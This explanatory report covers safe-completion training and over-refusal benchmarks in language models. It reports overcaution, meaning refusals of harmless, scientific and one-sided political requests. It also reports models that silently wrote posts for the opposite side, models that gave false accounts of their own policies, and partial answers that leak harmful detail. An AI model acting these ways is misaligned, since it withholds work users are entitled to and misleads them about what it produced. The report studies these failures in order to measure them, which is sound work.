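| Benign | Similar safety, small gain in helpfulness | Safer and more helpful |
| Dual-use | Safer, small gain in helpfulness | Safety up 9 percentage points, more helpful |
| Malicious | Similar safety, helpfulness up by more than 1 point | Safety up 10 percentage points, substantially more helpful |

The scoring scale explains the helpfulness gain for malicious prompts. A bare refusal scores 1, a reply that only offers safety education scores 2, and one with concrete alternatives for the user's goal scores 3. A model can therefore gain a point or two by replacing "I can't help with that" with sensible advice, even if the user gets nothing they asked for. The gain shows that the training changed how the model refuses, but not that users with bad intentions found the replies more useful.

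In the controlled comparison, replies to dual-use prompts, which are closer to the fireworks question, were safer and slightly more helpful. This supports the research's central claim that training a model to judge its output works better than training it to guess the user's intent.

The researchers also had a model rate how harmful the unsafe replies were, without showing it OpenAI's policy. In both comparisons, the model with safe-completion training made less severe mistakes. They also tested the models on 620 prompts related to biological risks, including some harmless ones. In the controlled comparison, the two models were equally safe, and safe-completion training raised helpfulness by about half a point. In the production comparison, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe replies posed moderate or high harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's unsafe replies.

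Human reviewers broadly agreed with the automatic ratings. For 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, three to five reviewers compared replies without knowing which model had written them and without seeing OpenAI's policy:

| Human judgement | Controlled: refusal training | Controlled: safe-completion training | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply is safe or borderline safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
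| Reply is the more helpful of the two | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The remaining helpfulness judgements were ties. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training reduced the share of replies that reviewers rated clearly unsafe by a third. GPT-5 Thinking's share was half of o3's. Reviewers also preferred the models with safe-completion training when they considered safety and helpfulness together. In the controlled comparison, the advantage was much larger in helpfulness than in safety, where the average rating rose only from 2.51 to 2.57 out of 3.

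The experiments provide little evidence about offensive wording. About 67% of the prompts concerned illicit behaviour and fewer than 14% concerned hate, and the human reviewers saw only prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training made replies to malicious prompts about hate safer, but more reliable refusals could explain this. The researchers didn't measure whether a model would write the tenant's letter without the slur, keep its angry tone or tell her about the change.

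OpenAI also wrote the policy, trained the models and designed the evaluation. The human reviewers applied their own standards, which provides a partial check, but OpenAI recruited them and chose the prompts. In GPT-5's system card, which describes the model's safety testing, OpenAI reports the same improvements and refers readers to the research paper, so the card doesn't add independent evidence.

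### Tests by outsiders

An outside test was less favourable. According to Futurism, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found harmful content in 63 of 120 replies from GPT-5 and 52 of 120 from GPT-4o. For example, GPT-5 offered to help with a fictionalised suicide note, while GPT-4o refused. If the whole note is dangerous, a model can't make it safe by removing one element, and a model that tries to help safely may miss this.

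The test doesn't isolate the effect of safe-completion training, because GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ in many other ways. With only 120 replies from each, the gap could also be due to chance. DIGIT reports that the group accused OpenAI of trading safety for user retention, but counting harmful replies can't establish a motive. The result is still a reason not to assume a method that works for questions about explosives will work as well for users in distress.

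OpenAI replied that the study didn't reflect improvements made in early October 2025. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports that an October 3 update reduced undesirable responses in conversations with distressed users by 65–80%. OpenAI measured this itself, using language models as graders. The update followed work with more than 170 mental health experts, so any improvement it made can't be credited to the original safe-completion training.

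*DUAL-Bench* (Ren, Nakov and Naseem, 2025) tested 18 models that can interpret images. It showed each model pictures of written instructions, some harmful, and asked it to describe them. A safe completion had to describe the harmless parts, such as the background and lettering, and warn about the dangerous text without giving operational details. GPT-5-Nano had the highest safe completion rate, at 12.9%. The full GPT-5 scored 2.2% and answered directly in 97% of cases.

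These low scores come from a questionable test of safe completion. If a picture contains only the question "How to make a bomb?", a model that reads it out has described the picture by repeating text the user supplied, without telling anyone how to make a bomb. The scores show that models rarely add the warning Ren and colleagues wanted, which is a different failure from giving away dangerous information.

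### How examples of refusal affect harmless requests

Developers still need to train models on example refusals for requests with a harmful core, and the way those refusals begin can affect how a model responds to harmless requests. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) divided the usual refusal into a stock phrase, such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", and the reason that follows. They trained small models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only the form of the safety replies. They tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that look dangerous, such as a question about blowing up a balloon.

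The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with two test sets of each kind:

| Safety replies used in training | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase only | 48% and 44% | 3% and 2% |
| Stock phrase and reason | 39% and 41% | 2% and 2% |
| Reason only | 71% and 60% | 2% and 6% |
| Reason only, naming what is wrong with the particular request | 80% and 72% | 4% and 5% |

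Removing the stock phrase made the model much more willing to answer harmless questions. It also answered somewhat more of the harmful ones on one test set. Kim and Kim describe the loss of safety as rare, but a rise from 2% to 6% could matter a lot for dangerous subjects. The tradeoff looks much better in ordinary use, where most questions are harmless.

Another experiment suggests that repeating a stock opening is part of the problem. When Kim and Kim began the safety replies with "Thank you for asking!" instead of a refusal, the model still answered only 44% and 46% of the harmless requests in the two sets. Replacing the single refusal phrase with 15 different ones raised the rate to 55% on both sets, still below the results for reasons alone.

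The models also learned to associate the refusal phrase with particular words. When Kim and Kim added it only to training replies about requests containing "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing that word, down from 88%. The same happened with "drug", "kill" and "steal". The result for "money" is less clear, because the model answered fewer questions containing "money" whichever word the researchers chose.

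A model could learn to associate slurs with refusal in the same way. Examples that explain what is wrong with a particular request should make this less likely. But the replies in this study are still refusals, so a developer who wants the model to reword requests also needs examples in which it writes the letter without the slur. The main experiments used models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial ones, and larger models may rely less on such cues.

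### Whether partial answers give too much away

The main objection to safe-completion training is that a partial answer can help someone who wants to do harm. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained with too much emphasis on helpfulness can leak unsafe detail, especially in dual-use cases.

They reply that refusal-trained models also reveal harmful details, often more serious ones. The refusal-trained o3 gave a complete answer to the fireworks question when the wording seemed innocent. A model trained to judge its output should withhold the same details however the user phrases the question. The severity ratings also suggest that its remaining mistakes do less damage.

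Giving only the safe part of an answer works well for questions whose purpose is unclear. It works less well for openly malicious requests, which refusal-trained models already handle fairly well. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training slightly reduced safety on malicious prompts about illicit behaviour. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were probably minor, but a developer could reasonably keep plain refusals for the most dangerous of these requests.

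The experiments also don't measure what a persistent user can collect over several conversations, because the graders assessed each reply separately. The severity ratings therefore don't settle the objection.

In *ALTSTEER*, Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026) propose a way to measure leaks from the alternatives that models offer. They also change how a model replies without retraining it. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful requests it refuses and harmful requests it answers to find a pattern associated with refusing. They then compare explained refusals with short ones to find a second pattern, associated with explanations and alternatives. When the model's activity on a new request resembles the refusal pattern, software adds both patterns to its activity as it writes. The refusal pattern is strong at first and fades as the second pattern grows stronger.

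Kwon and colleagues report that this training led two small models to reply more constructively to harmful requests without making them less useful on harmless tasks. They define the leakage rate as the share of replies containing something unsafe, among those that offer an alternative. A low rate can be misleading because it doesn't reflect how often a model offers alternatives. If one model offers them in 10% of its replies and 10% of those are unsafe, then 1% of all its replies are unsafe. If another offers them in 80% of its replies and 5% of those are unsafe, then 4% of all its replies are unsafe, which is four times the first model's share even though its leakage rate is half as high.

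Any such measure also depends on a grader that can recognise a dangerous detail. When Mu and colleagues tested graders of four sizes on judgements such as whether a reply contained an apology, average accuracy rose from 44% for the smallest to 94% for the largest. Judging whether a general explanation would help somebody make a weapon is much harder. If the grader misses a dangerous detail during training, the model can receive a high reward for including it, and a similar grader may miss the same detail when the developer tests the finished model.

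## Checking whether a model chooses well

A model that has learned to reword requests can still reword the wrong ones. Some mistakes are obvious from the reply alone, but others appear only when someone compares the reply with the request or with what the model wrote for another user.

| Error | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing when removing the element would have been enough | The tenant in case A gets "I can't help with that" | In the reply itself |
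| Removing an essential element | The novelist in case D gets a complete scene in which the racist speaks politely | By comparing the scene with the request |
| Softening the user's opinion along with the slur | The tenant's demand that the landlord act becomes a suggestion that he look into it | By comparing the force of the letter with the force she asked for |
| Rewording one political side more than the other | The model removes insults from posts against immigration and leaves them in posts for it | By comparing many pairs of requests |
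| Helping with a harmful core because it came with a story | The user in case E gets working instructions and a line of fiction | By asking an expert whether the instructions would work |

Refusals are the easiest of these to count, which is probably one reason most tests focus on them. A softened letter or a cleaned-up scene looks like a success because the text is complete and fluent.

### What refusal tests measure

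XSTest, from 2023, was the first test designed to measure over-refusal. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a set of 250 handwritten prompts that are safe but resemble unsafe ones. For example, a question about how to kill a frozen computer program is harmless despite the alarming word. OR-Bench, from 2024, applied the same idea to 80,000 prompts and 32 models, and found that models with stronger safety training also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

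These tests now do little to distinguish recent models from one another. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) gave prompts from ten public test sets to six models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and described the classic over-refusal sets as "close to saturated".

Models still over-refuse in specialised subjects. Weidener and colleagues gave 19 models the same 141 prompts about protein design, and refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% across models. The prompts came in sets of three, which described the same task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, and a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled organism. Because the task stayed the same, a difference in refusals within a set should reflect how the model judged the target.

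The refusal rate alone was a poor measure of that judgement. Weidener and colleagues also used Youden's index, the share of risky prompts a model refuses minus the share of harmless prompts it refuses. A model that refuses everything or nothing scores 0. Grok 4.20 had the highest score, 0.787, although it ranked seventh by refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 65% lower than earlier versions without getting better at detecting risky prompts, which implies that it refused more harmless ones.

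Nine of the 18 leading models hedged but still helped with some of the riskiest prompts. A yes-or-no count of refusals doesn't capture these partial answers. Three models failed a separate check by answering prompts that every model should have refused.

A high score on this index doesn't show that a model refused the right requests. All the main prompts describe legitimate research, so a scientist working on a toxin could reasonably object to being refused. It is also unclear what the test measured, because almost all of the refusals from Anthropic's models had the same recorded reason. Weidener and colleagues think this reflects the company's system for delivering the models more than case-by-case reasoning. If a filter blocks a request before the model replies, training the model to rephrase requests won't help the user.

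None of these tests would catch the error in case D, because leaving the slur out of a scene isn't a refusal. Even OpenAI's own evaluation of safe completion, which also rated helpfulness, didn't check whether a reply had removed something the user needed.

### Requests on both sides of an argument

Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama (2024), in *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, tested whether chatbots would help with both sides of disputes over subjects such as abortion and the origin of Covid-19. They work at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University that advocates for freedom of expression. They submitted 28 prompts once each through the chatbots' public websites. Ten asked what arguments people give for a controversial view, and 18 asked for a Facebook post defending one. On average, the five chatbots that gave usable results supplied the arguments 94% of the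 time but wrote the posts 39% of the time.

The refusals were lopsided on some topics. Four of the five chatbots would write a post saying that transgender women should be allowed in women's tournaments, but none would write one saying they should not. Likewise, four would write a post against banning abortion, and none would write one in favour. The fifth chatbot, Claude 2, treated both sides equally because it refused to write any of the 18 posts.

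Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues (2025) repeated the exercise with eight newer models and 64 prompts, which added topics such as Taiwan and the war in Ukraine. They counted a reply as a refusal if it declined or contradicted the request, but not if it did the task and added counterarguments. The table shows the share of prompts accepted by models from the three companies that appear in both studies.

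| Developer | Arguments, 2024 | Arguments, 2025 | Posts, 2024 | Posts, 2025 | All, 2024 | All, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 100% | 100% | 0% | 58% | 36% | 73% |
| Google | 70% | 100% | 33% | 85% | 46% | 91% |
| OpenAI | 100% | 100% | 56% | 68% | 71% | 80% |

Among the other models in 2025, xAI's Grok 4 accepted every prompt, Meta's and Mistral's models accepted 95%, DeepSeek's 80% and Alibaba's 53%. Only the two Chinese models refused to list arguments, always on subjects sensitive in China.

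The models from Anthropic and Google almost certainly became more willing to write contentious posts. Posts made up nearly the same share of the prompts in both years, so an easier mix of tasks doesn't explain the rise. But the new topics may have been easier. The researchers also switched from websites to APIs, though they found no significant difference between the two when they compared them on 12 prompts per model. The published acceptance rates combine both sides of each dispute, so they don't show whether the 2024 imbalance remains.

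Neither study's scoring would reliably detect a softened opinion. In 2024, the chatbot Pi wrote 55 words on the arguments against transgender women competing in women's tournaments and 92 words explaining why those arguments were wrong. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama counted this as an acceptable answer. The response is tolerable as a reply to a question, but someone who wanted a text to publish under her own name couldn't use it.

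In a companion chapter to the 2025 report by Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues, Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University looked for changes of this kind. They had AI models turn 50 news headlines into 264 opinion questions, then asked four models to answer each question both "yes" and "no" and to write a social media post for each side. The models refused nothing, so all four would have scored perfectly on a count of refusals. But when asked for a "no" post, GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 wrote a "yes" post 22% of the time, Grok 4 6% of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash 3% of the time. For example, DeepSeek was asked to argue against funding public broadcasting but praised it as a lifeline for education and culture. The models did not explicitly say that they had switched sides.

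The cause of these reversals is less clear. The researchers gave each model a confusing instruction: identify the arguments for a "no" answer and use them in a post that didn't directly answer the question. When they just had to answer "no", GPT-4o and DeepSeek took the wrong side only 3% and 4% of the time. Either the models were more cautious about posts or they lost track of the task. GPT-4o also classified the stance of every text, including its own, and its labels were 89% accurate when checked against human coders. Whatever the cause, a user who asked for one of these posts would have received an argument for the other side.

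The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) describes a similar test that varied the country in the request. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for flyers and poems criticising governments and their leaders. On average, the models refused 14% of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34% of requests about countries that restrict it. The Board used few prompts and doesn't claim to know the cause.

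Some models told the Board that they had a general policy against criticising named leaders, but then wrote critical flyers about Donald Trump or King Charles. Comparing requests can therefore expose false explanations as well as unequal treatment. If a model tells the volunteer in case B that it never insults officials, a tester can ask it to insult an official on the other side.

### Scoring a rewrite

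Judging a rewording takes more than counting refusals. Researchers in text detoxification, the task of rewriting an abusive sentence politely while keeping its meaning, have developed scores for this. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) describes the three usual ones: whether a classifier labels the new text non-toxic, how close its meaning is to the original's, and how fluent it is.

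Researchers sometimes multiply these scores, so that a rewrite has to do well on all three. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025), which describes an entry in a detoxification competition, gives the formula as

score = *F* × (0.4 × *S*ᵢ + 0.6 × *S*ₕ) × *T*

*F* is fluency and *T* is the removal of toxicity. *S*ᵢ is the rewrite's similarity to the input, and *S*ₕ is its similarity to a human's rewrite. All four usually fall between 0 and 1.

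Suppose a model rewrites the tenant's letter and gets 1 for removing toxicity, 0.9 for fluency, 0.7 for similarity to her version and 0.8 for similarity to the human rewrite. The combined similarity is 0.76 and the score is about 0.68. A fluent refusal with a similarity of 0.1 to both texts would score 0.1. The formula penalises refusal, which a toxicity score alone would not.

The similarity scores are the weakest part. A program converts each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction. Texts on the same subject that share most of their words tend to score highly. "The manager lied about the waiting list" and "The manager was mistaken about the waiting list" would probably score as very similar, even though the rewrite drops the accusation of lying. An angry letter that makes the tenant's complaint in different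 words might score lower than a timid one that copies most of her wording.

A correct rewording should also lose some of the original meaning, such as the contempt in the tenant's slur. Comparing the letter with a human rewrite helps, because the human has already decided what to keep, but the result then depends heavily on that one person's judgment.

Recent results suggest that removing toxicity is easier than keeping the meaning. *LLM in the Loop* (2025) trained two copies of a small model, one on rewrites by people and the other on rewrites by a large language model. The copy trained on the large model's rewrites scored slightly higher for removing toxicity, at 0.98, but lower for preserving meaning, at 0.70. This fits the worry that models clean up too much, but it isn't conclusive, because the similarity score used to measure meaning doesn't distinguish between losing the insult and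 losing the user's point.

*Evaluating Text Style Transfer* (2025) uses correlation to check whether automatic scores and human ratings rank rewrites similarly in nine languages. A developer should make the same comparison on letters, posts and fiction before relying on a score to choose between models. Even a very accurate detoxification score would give the wrong answer in case D, because it would rate the model higher for removing toxic words that the scene needs.

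### A test with 300 requests

A developer could test the choice with 100 requests that have a non-essential harmful element, 100 that have an essential one and 100 that have a harmful core. The second group should include only material that a model may supply, such as a slur in dialogue or a threat in a message that needs translating. It should exclude requests for a nerve agent, even when their purpose is respectable.

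Where possible, the same harmful words should appear in all three groups, much as Weidener and colleagues kept the task constant within each set. For example, a slur could appear in a complaint, in a racist character's dialogue, and in a request for an abusive leaflet with a line of story attached. A model that reacts only to the slur will then do badly in at least one group.

The following results are invented:

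| Requests | Right reply | Result | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with a non-essential element | Open rewording | 80 reworded, 20 refused | 20 |
| 100 with an essential element | Comply | 60 left intact, 40 altered | 40 |
| 100 with a harmful core | Withhold the harmful content | 85 refused, 15 helped | 15 |

The model should have helped with the 200 requests in the top two rows, and it refused 20 of them, or 10%. This refusal rate understates the problem because it leaves out the 40 requests that the model altered needlessly. If the developer counts those as failures too, the model failed on 60 of the 200 requests, or 30%.

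The refusal rate could also lead the developer to choose the wrong model. Suppose another model refuses 30 requests with a non-essential element but alters only 5 with an essential one. Its 15% refusal rate makes it look worse, but it fails 35 users instead of 60.

The developer should report the 15 replies that helped with a harmful core separately and say what those requests were about. In a combined error rate of 25% (75 out of 300), a reply that makes a novel's racist character polite counts as much as one that helps someone build a working bomb. With only 100 requests in the group, a measured rate of 15% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 9% to 23%, so a small difference between two models means little.

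The 80 reworded texts still need checking. Judges should record whether the harmful element is gone, whether the user's opinion is as forceful as before, and whether the model accurately described the change. A rewording that keeps the slur's contempt in politer words fails the first check. One that turns the tenant's anger into mild disappointment fails the second, and one that removes the slur without saying so fails the third. For vague scenes like the one in case C, someone with technical knowledge also has to confirm that no reader could use the details.

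### Adding political pairs

The 300 requests wouldn't reveal political bias unless some of them differed only in viewpoint. The developer could add 50 pairs of posts, where one post in each pair argues for higher immigration, the other argues for lower, and both contain equally harsh insults. People from different parties should compare the insults before the test, because calling immigrants parasites and calling border guards thugs may not be equally harsh.

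Suppose the model treats both posts alike in 32 pairs. In 15 of the other 18, it softens only the post for lower immigration, and in 3 it softens only the post for higher immigration. An unbiased model would soften each side about equally often in those 18 pairs, and the chance of a split at least as uneven as 15 to 3 would be less than 1%, so this would be good evidence of bias. The total number of altered posts wouldn't show which side the model had softened more.

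The developer should read the result alongside the refusal rate, since a model can treat every pair alike by refusing both posts, as Claude 2 did. Because Tsirtsis and colleagues found slanted edits, judges also need to check whether a model that removed both insults weakened one of the arguments.

Testers should send each request several times because a model's replies vary. Weidener and colleagues tried each prompt five times, whereas The Future of Free Speech tried each prompt once in its two studies.

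### Who should grade what counts as essential

Human judges should see the user's aim as well as the request and the reply. A judge who reads only the finished scene in case D may think the polite version is better. If she also reads the user's aim, "show through his own speech that the character is a racist", she can see that this version fails. She should judge the draft before she reads the model's note about it, so that a persuasive note doesn't affect her view of the writing.

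The judges should decide which elements of a request are essential before anyone collects the model's replies. Otherwise a fluent rewrite may persuade them that the user never needed what it left out. The person who wrote the request can state its aim, but people who know that kind of text should decide whether the aim requires the element. Novelists and editors could judge dialogue, translators could judge translations, and lawyers could judge how exact a witness statement has to be. Three judges per request would be a reasonable minimum.

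People other than writers and editors should grade the harm. A novelist can't tell whether a bomb described in a story would work, and someone from the group that a slur targets may notice an insult that an editor misses. The developer's staff shouldn't make these decisions alone, because they may just apply the same rules they trained the model to follow.

AI judges can help with the volume of replies. Jordan had two of them label every reply as complied, partial, refused or clarify, and neither came from the company whose model they were judging. One author independently labelled 100 replies and, where the two judges agreed, matched them 91% of the time. But there was no separate label for a scene that the model completed but softened. An AI judge for the 300 requests would need an "altered" label and a statement of the user's aim, and the developer would have to check its labels against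 human labels.

### Reporting disagreement between graders

Judges will disagree about some elements, and an average can hide that. A common measure of agreement is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ ÷ *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is how often the judges disagree, and *D*ₑ is how often they would disagree by chance. If judges use the three kinds (non-essential, essential and harmful core) equally often, they would disagree by chance about 67% of the time. If they actually disagree 20% of the time, alpha is about 0.70. Perfect agreement gives 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Weidener and colleagues cite 0.667 as the lowest value that supports tentative conclusions.

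The rule for settling disagreements between judges can change the results. Weidener and colleagues used the most restrictive label when all three of their AI judges disagreed. Jordan counted a reply as compliant only if both judges did. Both rules make models look less helpful than a more generous rule would. Jordan also recalculated the main comparisons under four other rules, which shows how much the results depend on the rule.

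For the 300 requests, the developer should publish separate results for elements on which the judges agreed and elements on which they split. Suppose all three judges considered the element essential in 70 of the 100 requests in that group, and only two did in the other 30. If the model altered the element in 16 of the 70 and 24 of the 30, most of its 40 alterations were in cases where one judge also thought the user could do without the element. The 16 are clear mistakes, but the developer should look at the other 24 again before training the model to leave such elements in.
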